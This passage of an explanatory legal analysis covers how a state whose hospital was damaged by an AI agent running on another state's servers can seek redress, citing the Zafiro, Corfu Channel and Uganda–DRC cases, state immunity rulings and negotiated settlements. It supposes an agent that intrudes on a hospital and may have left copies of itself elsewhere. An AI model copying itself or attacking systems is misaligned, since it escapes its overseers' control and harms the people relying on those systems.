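Sometimes nobody can tell who caused which losses. In the *Zafiro* case of 1925, the crew of an American ship and unknown others had looted property. The tribunal held the United States liable for all the losses because nobody could identify the others' share, but it refused interest. B could cite this case if it cannot separate the damage done by the agent on A's servers from damage done by a copy elsewhere, but it would have to prove that the agent on A's servers did a substantial part.

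### Where B can bring the claim

The International Court of Justice can decide the case only if both states have consented. They can consent to this dispute alone, or they may have consented in advance through a treaty or a general declaration. A treaty clause usually covers only disputes about that treaty, which is why the Court could judge Serbia under the Genocide Convention but not for everything else it was accused of in the war. B will struggle to find a clause that covers a hospital break-in. General declarations are broader, but many states have never made one and others attach exceptions. The United States withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, so Australia could not take the OpenAI intrusion to the Court without American agreement.

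Arbitration also needs consent, but the parties can choose the arbitrators, limit the questions and keep sensitive evidence confidential. That may suit a government that would rather pay compensation than explain its networks in public.

If a private company owns the hospital, A may also object that the company must first try A's courts. Article 44 preserves that requirement for claims a state brings on behalf of its nationals.

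B's own courts are a poor alternative, because state immunity generally protects a foreign government from being sued for its official acts. Many countries make an exception for injuries on their territory, but courts disagree about whether it covers attacks launched from abroad. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by an American who said Ethiopia had infected a computer in Maryland with spyware, because the wrong had not taken place entirely in the United States. In 2022 the High Court in London allowed a Saudi dissident's spyware claim against Saudi Arabia to proceed, though later appeals may have changed the law on such cases. Even a successful claimant may be unable to seize the state's property.

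Private defendants don't have this protection. In the tenant variant, the hospital could sue the company that ran the agent, and perhaps the developer. Such a suit may be the quickest way to recover some money. B can pursue A separately, as long as nobody is paid twice for the same loss.

B can also take the matter to the United Nations. In 1947 the Security Council recommended that Britain and Albania take the Corfu dispute to the Court, and they did. A permanent member can veto stronger action, so going to the Council will not help much if A or a close ally of A is a permanent member. But diplomats do not have to meet a court's standard of proof. B can also hold A to the voluntary norm against knowingly hosting harmful cyber operations, even if A denies that the duty is binding.

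### If A consents to none of this

B probably cannot get a binding judgment against A without A's consent. B can still publish its evidence, organise sanctions with allies and keep lawful countermeasures in place until A negotiates.

The injured state's realistic aim is a settlement in which A pays some compensation without admitting liability. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up and accepted C$3 million in 1981. The United States maintained that its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a mistake, but agreed to pay China $28 million for the building.

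A judgment would not guarantee payment either. Albania did not settle the *Corfu Channel* award until the 1990s, more than forty years later. Uganda called the judgment against it "unfair and wrong" but paid anyway. Africanews' *Uganda pays DRC $65m in first installment of war reparations* (2022) reports that Uganda's finance ministry confirmed the payment in September 2022, the first of five annual instalments due through 2026. Africa Confidential's *Kampala pays war reparations to Kinshasa* treats the payment as a sign that relations with Congo were improving. A may likewise pay because it wants something else from B, such as a trade agreement or an end to sanctions.

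The injured state should ask for the logs and a technical account of the incident before it argues about compensation. The host state can provide both without admitting fault, and the injured state needs them to find out whether the system left copies of itself behind.
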